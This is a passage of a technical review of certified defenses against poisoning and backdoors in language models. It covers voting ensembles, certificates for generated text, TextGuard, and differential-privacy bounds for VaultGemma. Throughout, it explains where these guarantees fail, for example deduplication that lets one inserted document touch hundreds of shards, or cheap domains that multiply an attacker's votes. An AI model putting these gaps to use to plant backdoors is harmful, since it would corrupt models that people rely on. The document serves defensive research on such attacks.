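Even with deterministic training, the vote-margin proof behind the certificate fails if the developer prepares the data in a way that makes documents depend on one another. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) showed the same weakness in proofs of differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a model. Removing duplicates before training can void the privacy proof, because the presence of one example determines whether others stay in the dataset.

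A certificate with a radius of 250 depends on each inserted document changing only one base model, but deduplication can let one insertion change hundreds. Suppose 600 newspapers have each published a shortened version of the same agency report. Each version is 90 percent similar to the full report but only 81 percent similar to any other version. A program that treats documents as duplicates at 85 percent similarity keeps all 600, and hashing spreads them over about 452 of 1,002 shards. An attacker then posts the full report, which counts as a duplicate of every version. The program now removes all 600 versions if it deletes every document that has a duplicate, or at least 599 if it keeps one document from each group. Either way, the insertion changes the training data of about 450 base models.

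Debenedetti and colleagues produced this effect with photographs. They made altered versions of a CIFAR-10 image, each close to the original but not to the others. On average, deduplication kept six versions when the original was absent and only one when it was present.

If the developer assigns documents to shards by hashing their content, exact duplicates land in the same shard, so removing them within each shard has the same result as removing them from the whole corpus. Near-duplicates, however, usually land in different shards.

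A developer could keep global deduplication and account for its effect in the proof. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) takes this approach for differential privacy. For a voting defense, if inserting or removing one raw document changes at most s documents after processing, a radius of r for the processed data covers ⌊r/s⌋ raw documents. In the newspaper example, s is at least 599, so a radius of 250 does not cover even one raw document.

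Quality filters can also make whether one document is kept depend on other documents. If the developer trains a classifier on the corpus to recognize good pages, one document can slightly shift the classifier's scores and push other pages across the cutoff. Filters meant to catch poison have the same flaw when they judge a document by its similarity to others, so running one before partitioning can void the certificate.

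A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a corpus. If two pairs are nearly tied, one document can determine which pair the tokenizer merges, and every base model then trains on differently split text. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 contains individual Reddit usernames, which shows that a small part of the data can affect the vocabulary.

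Donaghy and colleagues' pipeline contains two more examples. It joins documents end to end and cuts the text into windows of 4,097 tokens. If a developer assigned these windows to shards instead of whole documents, one inserted document would shift the contents of every later window. The pipeline also sets how often to draw from each source, such as web pages or code, based partly on the average length of that source's documents. Adding one document changes the average slightly, which can change the order in which documents from every source appear. If all base models used the same averages, the document could affect all of them.

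Developers' decisions can also carry information between shards. Donaghy and colleagues noticed gradients slowly growing after about 116 billion tokens and changed the model's attention mechanism to stop it. If a developer saw this in one base model and changed all 501, the data in that model's shard would have influenced the other models. The same happens if the developer uses validation text from the corpus to choose a checkpoint for every model.

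| Step | Repair | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicates | Compare documents only within a shard | Near-duplicates in other shards remain, so there is more text to train on |
| Quality filter | Train it on separate trusted data, then freeze it | The developer has to collect and protect that data |
| Filter against poison | Run it separately on each shard | It has fewer documents to compare |
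| Tokenizer | Fix the vocabulary in advance from trusted text | It may split new words and rarer languages into more tokens |
| Cutting text into windows | Assign whole documents to shards first | Almost none |
| Data mixture and training length | Fix them in advance or calculate them for each shard | The mixture may suit the full corpus less well |
| Checkpoint selection and mid-run fixes | Set an automatic rule in advance and apply it to each shard separately | The developer can't use one model's problems to improve the others |

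The repairs also have to start from the raw data. Donaghy and colleagues used public datasets that other groups had already deduplicated and filtered. Partitioning such a dataset can give a certificate against changes to the processed files, but not against changes to the web pages they came from. The certificate also doesn't cover anything else that all base models share, including a pretrained backbone.

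### Documents, domains and contributors

A radius of 250 documents may not protect against even one attacker. Someone who controls a website can publish 10,000 pages, and hashing them by content into 1,002 shards would put at least one in practically every shard. Attackers can also buy expired domains instead of building a site.

The developer can instead hash each page's web domain, so that all pages from one domain go to the same shard and can change only one vote. The proof stays the same, but r is now a number of domains. For a given vote margin this is a stronger guarantee, since any 250 documents come from at most 250 domains, and each domain can contain any number of poisoned pages. The developer has to hash the registered domain, because its owner can create unlimited subdomains for free.

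Hashing by domain makes the shards uneven. Donaghy and colleagues' dataset has 450.5 billion tokens, or about 0.9 billion for each of 501 shards. One archive of scientific papers contributes about 19 billion tokens, 21 times the size of the average shard. If the whole archive went to one shard, only one of the 501 base models would train on it, and that model would have only one vote.

For large platforms, the developer could hash by account or code repository instead. The developer has to fix the list of these platforms in advance, because an attacker could exploit a rule based on size. For example, if the rule split any domain with more than a million pages, an attacker could add one page to a domain at the limit and spread a million pages across the shards.

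Hashing by domain also gives little protection against comments on many sites. Thousands of comments on one site can change only one vote, but comments on 251 sites can exceed a radius of 250. To measure the radius in commenters instead of sites, the developer would have to separate each comment from the page around it and identify who wrote it.

Hashing by content protects better than hashing by domain against text that other sites copy. If 300 sites reprint the same press release word for word, content hashing puts every copy in one shard. Domain hashing spreads the copies over about 259 of 1,002 shards, so the author of a single press release could exceed a radius of 250. Domain hashing protects better against an attacker who fills a site with different pages, because it puts all of them in one shard.

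For fine-tuning data, the natural unit is often the contributor. Suppose 100 crowdworkers each write 100 examples, and the data is split into 181 shards. Hashing by example spreads each worker's examples over about 77 shards. Hashing by worker limits each worker to one vote, but 100 workers can fill at most 100 shards. The certificate can therefore cover at most 50 dishonest workers, and only if the vote is unanimous.

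Counting sources helps only if an attacker can't easily create new ones. A new domain typically costs around $10 a year, so 251 of them would cost about $2,500, and accounts on many platforms are free. A developer can make creating sources harder by accepting only established domains or contributors with verified identities, but this excludes useful data, and an attacker can still buy an established domain after it expires.

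## Certifying generated text

When a training pipeline meets every condition of the vote-margin proof, the proof certifies only a single vote, such as the label of a photograph. A language model may choose hundreds of tokens per answer, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Ghitu and Wicker extended the proof to text generated this way. They know of no earlier formal guarantee against poisoning meant to produce a specific harmful output.

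### Why a certificate for each token is not enough

One of their examples is a laboratory instruction, "Add 2.3g of CuSO4 to the solution and heat to 60°C." Suppose the base models vote on each token in turn, and the vote for the "3" in "2.3g" has a certified radius of 9. The models cast that vote given the preceding text, "Add 2." If an attacker can change the first word to "Pipette" with only two poisoned examples, every later vote has a different context, and the certificate for the "3" no longer applies.

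A developer could instead treat each complete answer as a single class label and have each model vote for one. The models would then rarely agree, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Twenty models may well write 20 different answers to the same open-ended question, in which case each answer has one vote and the certified radius is zero.

### Stability and validity

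Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. A text is stable at budget r if no attacker who inserts or removes up to r training examples can change any of its tokens. It is valid at budget r if no such attacker can make the model produce an output from a list of harmful ones. The laboratory instruction needs stability, because any change to a quantity may matter. Validity is enough for advice on cleaning a kitchen counter, which can begin with "You" or "To" but must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

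The margin formula of Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) already certifies stability for a single token. It is too pessimistic for validity because it counts an attack as successful once the runner-up wins, even if the attacker needs a different token to win. Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) calculates how many votes an attacker has to move to make a particular token win.

Suppose ten base models vote, and token A gets six votes, B three and C one. Moving two votes from A to B leaves A with four and B with five, which changes the output, so the certified radius for stability is 1. If C is the harmful token, moving two votes to it gives it three, while A still has at least four. Moving three votes from A to C leaves A and B with three each and C with four, so C wins. The certified radius for validity against C is therefore 2.

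In general, the cheapest attack takes votes from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on, and gives all of them to the target. Write V_c for the votes of token c and V_t for those of the target. The attacker needs the smallest q for which

Σ max(0, V_c − (V_t + q − 1)) ≤ q,

where the sum runs over all tokens except the target. After the attack the target has V_t + q votes, so every other token can keep at most one fewer. The left side counts the votes that the attacker has to take away to get there, and the attacker moves only q votes in total. (If the target wins ties, the −1 drops out.) The certified radius is q − 1.

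The two guarantees differ most when a few harmless tokens split the vote. If 20 models divide evenly between "You" and "To", one changed vote can switch the output between them, but forcing a third token takes at least seven. If the 20 models instead vote for 20 different tokens, two changed votes can force any token. When the models all agree on a harmless token, about ten changed votes can force a harmful one, so validity has the same ceiling of roughly half the number of shards.

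### From one token to phrases and conversations

Ghitu and Wicker's sequential certificate covers an answer token by token, from left to right. Suppose every token has a radius of at least r, calculated with the ensemble's own earlier tokens as context. An attacker who changes r examples corrupts at most r models, so the first token stays the same. The context for the second token is therefore unchanged, so again at most r votes can differ, and this continues to the end of the answer. The radius of the whole answer is the smallest radius among its tokens. If five tokens have radii of 9, 6, 7, 2 and 8, the first three are stable against 6 changed examples, but the whole answer is stable against only 2.

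Long answers are therefore hard to certify. If each token independently had a 90 percent chance of reaching the required radius, every token would reach it in 35 percent of 10-token answers and in about 0.003 percent of 100-token answers.

To certify validity against a harmful sentence, the developer gives the models the prompt and the harmful words so far at each position, and TPA calculates how many changes would make them write the next harmful word. An attacker has to win the vote at every position to get the whole sentence, so a single word that the attacker can't force is enough to rule it out. Ghitu and Wicker's sequential certificate is stricter. It uses the smallest radius across all positions, so it holds even if the model has already written the beginning of the sentence.

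If the models vote on whole phrases to save time, the same formulas apply, with phrases in place of tokens. But a phrase that differs by one token counts as a different vote. If each model matches the most common choice 95 percent of the time at each token, it matches a 5-token phrase 77 percent of the time, a 20-token phrase 36 percent and a 100-token phrase 0.6 percent. Under token voting, a model that is outvoted at one position receives the winning token as context, so it can match the majority at the next.

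In tests with five-token phrases, the certificates for the first ten tokens were about as strong as under token voting, and later phrases were more stable than early ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models' answers tended to converge on the same stock refusal, so high stability can mean that all the models are declining to answer.

The multi-turn certificate assumes that the attacker must succeed repeatedly. For example, if a user who gets dangerous cleaning advice asks "Are you sure?", the attack succeeds only if the model repeats the advice. The same corrupted models must win both votes, which may be harder than winning either one. Ghitu and Wicker adapt the collective certificate that Chen and colleagues developed for bagging. An optimization program searches for the choice of corrupted shards that breaks the most answers at once.

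This guarantee helps against an attacker who wants to do widespread damage, but it doesn't help a user who acts on the first answer. The experiments also used batches of 100 separate prompts rather than real conversations. In a conversation, the second prompt includes the first answer, so an attacker who changes the first answer also changes the context for the next vote.

### Twenty models trained on human preferences

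Ghitu and Wicker tested these certificates on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses. They divided it into 20 shards and trained an adapter on each with direct preference optimization (DPO), starting from the same pretrained model each time. They repeated this for three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. The certificates cover only changes to the preference data.

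For validity, the harmful target was the helpful but potentially unsafe response in each pair. In the table, the stable prefix is the average number of tokens from the start of the answer that the attacker can't change. The validity horizon is the average length over which the attacker can't induce the harmful response. The stability columns use plain DPA and the validity columns use TPA, without collective certificates.

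| Model | Budget (r) | First token stable | Stable prefix (tokens) | First harmful token ruled out | Validity horizon (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 | 100% | 20.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 1.4 | 99.1% | 19.3 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 | 54.8% | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3% | 5.8 | 100% | 20.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 1.3 | 98.5% | 18.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 0.3 | 26.2% | 8.2 |
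| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8% | 6.3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 2.1 | 95.6% | 21.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 0.5 | 38.6% | 8.6 |

Ghitu and Wicker require a lead of 2r + 1 votes for stability at budget r, or 19 votes at budget 9. With 20 models, only a unanimous vote meets this requirement, so the 45.5 percent for OLMo-1B is the share of prompts on which all 20 models chose the same first token. Later tokens are less stable than the first. If they were equally stable, OLMo-1B's average stable prefix at budget 5 would have been about 2.4 tokens, but it was 1.4.

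Run-off Election, which lets each model choose between the two leading tokens in a second round, helped far more here than on CIFAR-10 photographs, where it had added at most about three percentage points. At budget 9 it raised first-token stability to 62.0 percent for OLMo-1B, 42.4 percent for Gemma2-2B and 53.9 percent for Qwen1.5-4B. It may help more with a large vocabulary because dissenting votes scatter over many tokens in the first round, then go to the leader in the second. Even so, the stable prefix at budget 9 was at most 1.3 tokens.

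None of these figures measures the quality of the answers. Stability counts any text that stays the same, whereas certified accuracy for a classifier counts only correct labels. Twenty copies of the pretrained model with no further training would agree on every token, apart from random sampling. A developer can therefore gain stability by making fine-tuning change the models less. Results for the three models are consistent with this. Ghitu and Wicker set LoRA alpha, which scales an adapter's effect on the model, to 32 for OLMo-1B, 64 for Qwen1.5-4B and 128 for Gemma2-2B, and first-token stability at budget 9 falls as alpha rises. The models also differ in many other ways, so these results can't settle whether the more stable models simply learned less, but a comparison of stability at equal answer quality would.

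Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning is more stable than DPO. Their supervised experiment, which used 500 adapters, asked models to choose a software tool from a fixed list. Choosing from a list leaves much less room for disagreement than writing free text, so the task may explain the difference better than the training method does.

It is also unclear how the models voted. The main text describes a vote on each token in turn, but according to an appendix, each model wrote its answer only once and the stored answers were then compared. A vote on stored answers would also be valid, because an uncorrupted model's entire answer stays the same. But the fifth words of two answers may follow different openings, so the winning words might not form a sentence when put together. Agreement at later positions would also be rarer, which may be one reason the stable prefixes are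 so short.

The collective certificates raised the validity results sharply. At budget 9, the share of prompts on which the attacker can't force the first harmful token rose to 99.0 percent for OLMo-1B, 95.5 percent for Gemma2-2B and 92.6 percent for Qwen1.5-4B. These certificates limit how many prompts in a batch one attack can break. If the attacker targets only one prompt, the individual certificate applies instead, and it covers 26.2 percent of prompts for Gemma2-2B.

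The collective figures also look too high. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine of 20 shards. For any prompt where nine changes can force the harmful token, at least 24,310 of these choices (14.5 percent) succeed; a 17 to 3 vote has the fewest. Some single choice must therefore succeed on at least 14.5 percent of such prompts. For Gemma2-2B, 73.8 percent of prompts had no individual certificate at budget 9, so one attack could break at least 10.7 percent of all prompts, and the collective figure could be at most 89.3 percent. Unless the individual and collective results come from quite different votes, at least one of them is wrong.

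### Random sampling and fixed votes

The vote-margin proof requires an uncorrupted model to cast the same vote every time, but language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Ghitu and Wicker used a temperature of 0.25 in their stability experiments and 0.15 in their validity experiments, and they don't mention fixing the random seed.

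At a temperature of 0.25, a model that gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 percent picks the more likely one about 84 percent of the time. Twenty identical models would all pick that token in only about 3 percent of votes, whereas at temperature zero they would always do so. Sampling may therefore have made the reported certificates weaker than they needed to be. It also makes it unclear what they guarantee, because without a fixed seed the vote could change between runs even with no poisoning.

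A developer can prevent random sampling from changing the votes between runs by always taking each model's most likely token, but this makes the text less varied. Alternatively, the developer can derive the random numbers from the prompt and the token's position, so that a repeated request gives the same votes. If all models use the same random numbers, those with similar probabilities will usually pick the same token, so the text can vary between prompts without spreading the votes across many tokens.

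### Harm that can be reworded

A validity certificate rules out only exact strings. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't cover "combine ammonia and bleach", or the original sentence with "Sure." in front of it. In the HH-RLHF experiment, the harmful target was one stored response per prompt, but an attacker would probably accept any answer with the same content.

Adding more strings to the list doesn't scale. The output that is easiest to force sets the radius for the whole list, so adding strings can shrink the radius but never increase it. When the list contains every output except the current one, validity is the same as stability. Exact lists work better when the possible outputs are few and known in advance, such as the names of software tools.

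A developer could also sort phrases by meaning, for example into refusals and compliant answers, before counting the votes. The vote-margin proof still holds if a fixed rule assigns each phrase to a category regardless of the other phrases. But the certificate then covers only the category, and the attacker may be able to choose the wording within it.

Narang and colleagues, who cite Ghitu and Wicker, developed a more flexible way to recognize when models agree in meaning. At each step, each model generates several short continuations, and an encoder (a model that turns text into numbers) measures how similar they are. When continuations from different models are similar, the method gives their first tokens more weight. In one test, two models had learned to end their answers with a joke, but one introduced it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". Either marker appeared in 5 of 128 answers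 with exact matching and in 111 of 128 with the new method. The method has no poisoning certificate. A proof would have to limit how much support a corrupted model could give to tokens to which the other models assign low probability.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid both the list of harmful strings and the need for fixed votes. Their method draws a complete answer from a randomly chosen model, and all k models then calculate the probability that they would have written it. The developer assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which ones. The method accepts the answer with probability

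(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

The method is unlikely to accept an answer that only a few corrupted models are likely to write. After a rejection, it draws another answer, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then declines to answer. With at most ten attempts, the probability of an unsafe output is at most ten times the average probability across the s safest models. This bound holds for any set of unsafe outputs, such as every paraphrase of a dangerous instruction, without anyone having to list them.

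Although Kalai and colleagues don't measure attacks in training examples, their bound combines easily with partitioning. If an attacker changes nine examples, at least 11 of 20 base models are unaffected. Suppose those 11 models give dangerous advice on some prompt with an average probability of 1 in 10,000. Consensus sampling with up to ten attempts then gives such advice with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Unlike a stability certificate, this guarantee depends on the unaffected models being safe on that prompt.

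Consensus sampling's weakness is that it may decline to answer. Its bound on how often it declines holds only if most of the models are safe, which again limits r to less than half of k, and if the safe models give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. When Narang and colleagues tried the method on two models that each began its answers with a different unwanted word, it declined all 64 requests. A variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) keeps the rejected answers and, when the attempts run out, flips a coin to decide whether to decline or return one of them.

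### Triggers in the prompt

Ghitu and Wicker leave out attackers who also control the prompt. Each certificate covers only one input, so a prompt with a trigger needs its own, which the developer can calculate when the prompt arrives. But testing ordinary prompts in advance can't show that they will remain safe with an unknown trigger attached.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier defense for text classifiers, gives a guarantee of that kind. It divides the words of each text among the base models instead of dividing the examples. A hash function assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of k groups. Each base model trains on its own group's words from every training text, with the original labels, and new texts are split the same way before the vote. If the trigger is the made-up word "cf", it reaches only one base model, however many training examples contain it. A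 trigger of e different words can corrupt at most e models, so the usual margin formula gives how many trigger words the classifier can tolerate. Sorting the words within each group also makes the certificate independent of word order.

Pei and colleagues compared TextGuard with DPA on three datasets, assuming a one-word trigger in 1 percent of the training texts. TextGuard's certified accuracy was 39.0 percent on film reviews, 62.3 percent on toxic language and 75.9 percent on news topics. DPA achieved 12.4 percent on toxic language and zero on the other two. One percent of the toxic-language dataset is about 58 texts, so DPA would need at least 116 shards, whereas TextGuard used at most nine groups.

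The drawback is that each model sees only some of the words, about two when a 14-word text is split into seven groups. When Pei and colleagues assumed an attack on 10 percent of the toxic-language data, accuracy without a trigger was 76.1 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary classifier. Certified accuracy fell to 56.2 percent for one trigger word and 12.3 percent for three, the most that seven groups can tolerate.

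The guarantee also doesn't cover the damage from false labels. Backdoor attacks often change the labels of the poisoned texts, but Pei and colleagues compare the poisoned classifier with one trained on the same wrong labels without the trigger words, so the certificate covers only the effect of the trigger.

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) studies certificates against backdoors for text classifiers that use randomized smoothing, but these too protect only a label. TextGuard's method is especially hard to extend to generated text because it trains models on sorted fragments of sentences. A model can often recognize an insult from two words in any order, but it can't learn to write sentences from such fragments.

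### Preference attacks larger than the certificate

The largest budget in the HH-RLHF experiment was nine changes. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that planted a backdoor through DPO with 0.5 percent poisoned preference data, and another that manipulated models by reversing 0.3 percent of the preferences. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, those percentages would equal 500 and 300 pairs.

Reversing a preference counts as two changes, so a radius of 9 covers only four reversed preferences. Covering 300 reversed preferences would take at least 1,201 shards of about 83 pairs each, and a unanimous vote on every token. The developer can halve the number of shards by hashing the prompt and the two responses, but not which response people preferred, because a reversed pair then stays in its shard and affects only one model.

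*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in 2026, handles reversed preferences without an ensemble. It relies on the fact that reversing a pair shifts that pair's contribution to the training update by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current weights. One version removes the K pairs with the highest impact, and another gives high-impact pairs less weight. Both bound how far up to K reversed preferences can push the training update from the one that clean data would give. This bound does not guarantee that any token of the finished model's answers stays the same.

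## Certificates from differential privacy and from bounds on training updates

A bound on how much poisoned data can change one training update certifies the finished model only if a developer can track that change through every later update. Two families of methods do this for a single model, without splitting the data. Differentially private training adds enough random noise to each update to hide the effect of a few examples. Interval methods calculate, without adding noise, a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause.

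### Hiding an example in noise

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose data ends up in a training set. A randomized training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example and any set S of possible models,

P[training on D′ gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × P[training on D gives a model in S] + δ.

With ε = 2, one example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 7.4 times its original value, plus the small allowance δ. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped.

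The standard way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a variant of gradient training. At each step, it includes each example in the batch with a small probability q and computes a separate gradient for each included example. It then clips the gradients, shrinking any longer than a limit C to length C. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and uses the result to update the weights. A poisoned example, however extreme, can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise partly hides a shift of that size.

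To turn this into a poisoning certificate, let S be the set of models that contain a particular backdoor. Write p₀ for the probability that training on clean data produces such a model by chance, and pᵣ for the probability after an attacker has inserted or removed r examples. The first change gives p₁ ≤ e^ε p₀ + δ. Applying the definition again gives p₂ ≤ e^(2ε) p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε), and after r changes

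pᵣ ≤ e^(rε) p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((r−1)ε)).

This result is called group privacy. The privacy parameter ε becomes rε, and the δ term grows exponentially in r. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) quotes a common textbook version that rounds the δ term up to r e^(rε) δ.

The guarantee covers more than a vote margin does. S can be any set of models, such as those that write gibberish after some trigger, so one bound applies to all prompts and to answers of any length. The guarantee also still holds after later training on clean data, because S can be the set of models that would misbehave after that training. But it only bounds a probability. A developer who has trained one model can't tell whether that model is in S, and can only assume that p₀ is tiny.

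A certificate for a particular answer takes more work, because the developer has to estimate how often training would produce a model that gives that answer and how often it would produce one that gives the runner-up. With ε = 2, a single poisoned example could divide the winner's probability by 7.4 and multiply the runner-up's by 7.4, so the winner has to start out about 55 times as likely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves on this by using the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs that a training method satisfies, instead of one pair. It also corrects an earlier analysis that ignored how larger groups of examples have a larger effect on each update. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. Estimating the probabilities required training many models, so this version of the method loses the advantage of keeping only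 one.

### How much poison VaultGemma's guarantee covers

The largest openly available language model trained from scratch with differential privacy is Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used the same 13-trillion-token training set for Gemma 2 27B, which it trained without differential privacy.

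Suppose that clean training practically never produces the backdoor, so that p₀ is close to zero and only the δ term matters.

| Poisoned sequences (r) | Highest probability of a backdoored model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% |
| 5 | 0.00004% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 6% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 13 | no limit (the bound exceeds 100%) |

The textbook version of group privacy stops giving any guarantee two sequences earlier, at 11. Both limits are far below the 250 documents that backdoored models of up to 13 billion parameters.

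The gap between the attack and the guarantee is even wider when both are measured in sequences. VaultGemma's developers joined documents and cut the result into sequences. A document of 1,680 tokens, the average length of the 250 in the attack, would typically spread over two or three sequences, so all 250 would touch about 660. Some documents also entered the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. A single 1,680-token document that appears seven times accounts for at least 14 sequences, already more than the bound covers. The guarantee also applies only to changes made after the cutting, so it doesn't account for how an inserted document shifts the boundaries of later sequences.

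### A tighter calculation

Group privacy gives a pessimistic bound because it uses a single pair of ε and δ and compounds the worst case r times. Ganesh calculates the effect of the whole group directly. In each step, each of the attacker's r examples enters the batch with probability q, so the number in the batch follows a binomial distribution. Each example in the batch can shift the summed gradient by at most C. Ganesh compares the noise with and without this shift and combines the result over all steps.

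It also avoids a numerical problem. In an example with 2,000 steps, a widely used software library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the old method needs values of δ too small for the library to handle.

VaultGemma's published settings allow a rough estimate of the tighter calculation's result. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier σ of 0.61. If 13 trillion tokens make up 12.7 billion sequences, training drew each sequence about four times. Under a normal approximation for the sum over all steps, 50 poisoned sequences could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to at most a few percent. With 250 poisoned sequences, the bound is again practically 100 percent.

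The better calculation extends the guarantee from about a dozen sequences to several dozen, but not to 250, let alone 660. Better mathematics is unlikely to close the gap. Ganesh shows that some combination of data and loss function attains the bound exactly if an observer sees every intermediate model. According to *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023), the standard accounting for DP-SGD is tight for general loss functions even if the developer releases only the final model. A stronger guarantee would require adding more noise or making assumptions about the loss function or the data.

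By the same approximation, about six times as much noise would keep 660 poisoned sequences from raising the probability of a behavior from one in a million to more than roughly 1 percent. The developer could offset the extra noise with batches six times as large, but the dataset would also have to be six times as large to keep each poisoned sequence from appearing more often. Another model with 1 billion parameters would need about 78 trillion tokens. The number of poisoned documents a developer can cover grows with the dataset, as it does for voting, but from a low starting point.

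### What the noise does to a language model

VaultGemma is much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a conventionally trained model of the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks, with the older GPT-2 for comparison.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
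| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Its developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Reaching even this level took far more computation than one would expect from the model's size. Based on the number of steps and the batch size, training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data, and took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That is about 16 times the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments.

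Private training adds noise of a fixed size at each step, however many examples are in the batch. A larger batch reduces the noise's effect, so private training favors very large batches and small models. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this trade-off by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words, at 18 levels of noise. They treat the result of training as a function of model size, number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size.

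With 10²² training operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter instead of 20. VaultGemma's ratio, about 53,000, is in that range. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection, the best ratio behaved more like the ratio for ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary training.

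McKenna and colleagues also found that, with 100 million people contributing one sequence each and ε = 1, extra compute brings little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million parameters. Further improvement requires more data or a weaker guarantee. They estimate that optimally training a 1-billion-parameter model could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. An ε of 10 would be useless against poisoning, since it would allow two examples to multiply the probability of a backdoor by almost 500 million.

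### Why private models get more facts wrong

DP-SGD limits the influence of any small group of examples, including those that contain a true but rare fact. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private models leave such facts out or replace them with false ones. They gave several models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the articles, split the text into individual claims, and used another language model to check each claim against the real article.

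| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

Each figure is the average share of claims that were correct. VaultGemma scored below both newer Gemma models on every set. On the science articles it did no better than GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019, before any of those articles existed. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is twice as large, so private training may not explain the whole gap between them.

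A fine-tuning experiment isolates the effect better, because only the privacy setting changes. Ramesh and colleagues trained adapters for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on articles written after its pretraining data was collected. On the AI articles, 37.7 percent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9 percent before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned almost nothing from the new articles. Human raters also found more false and unsupported claims at ε = 16 than without privacy, though they often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims.

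In a third experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each appeared. Over 15 passes through the data, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass under ordinary training. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total, for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even with 900 repetitions.

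If the noise hides the influence of 250 poisoned documents that make a false claim, it also hides the influence of 250 honest documents that are the only source for some fact. A developer can partly get around this by letting the model look facts up.

### Following every reachable weight

Interval methods avoid the noise. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) keep a lower and an upper bound for each weight alongside ordinary gradient-based training. At every step, they bound the possible updates, allowing for any weights within the current bounds and any permitted poisoning of the batch, and widen the weight bounds to match. After training, they calculate the range of scores the model could give each class. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest possible score for every other, no permitted attack can change the answer. When the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer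 also has to clip gradients, because an unlimited gradient would make the bounds infinite.

The bounds are valid but tend to become too wide to be useful. A model with a single weight w shows why. The weight starts at 0, and each batch contains ten examples. Nine are clean, each with a gradient of w − 1, which pulls w toward 1. The attacker controls the tenth, whose gradient can be anything from −1 to 1 after clipping. Each step subtracts half the average gradient from w.

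In the first step, the clean gradients are all −1, so the average lies between −1 and −0.8 and the new weight lies between 0.4 and 0.5. In the second step, the clean gradients lie between −0.6 and −0.5, and the average lies between −0.64 and −0.35. To get the new lower bound, the method adds the smallest possible increase to the lowest weight, which gives 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. The new upper bound is 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82.

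The lowest weight an attack can reach is 0.62, not 0.575. The lower value combines a weight of 0.4 with clean gradients of −0.5, which occur only when the weight is 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, the clean gradients are −0.6.

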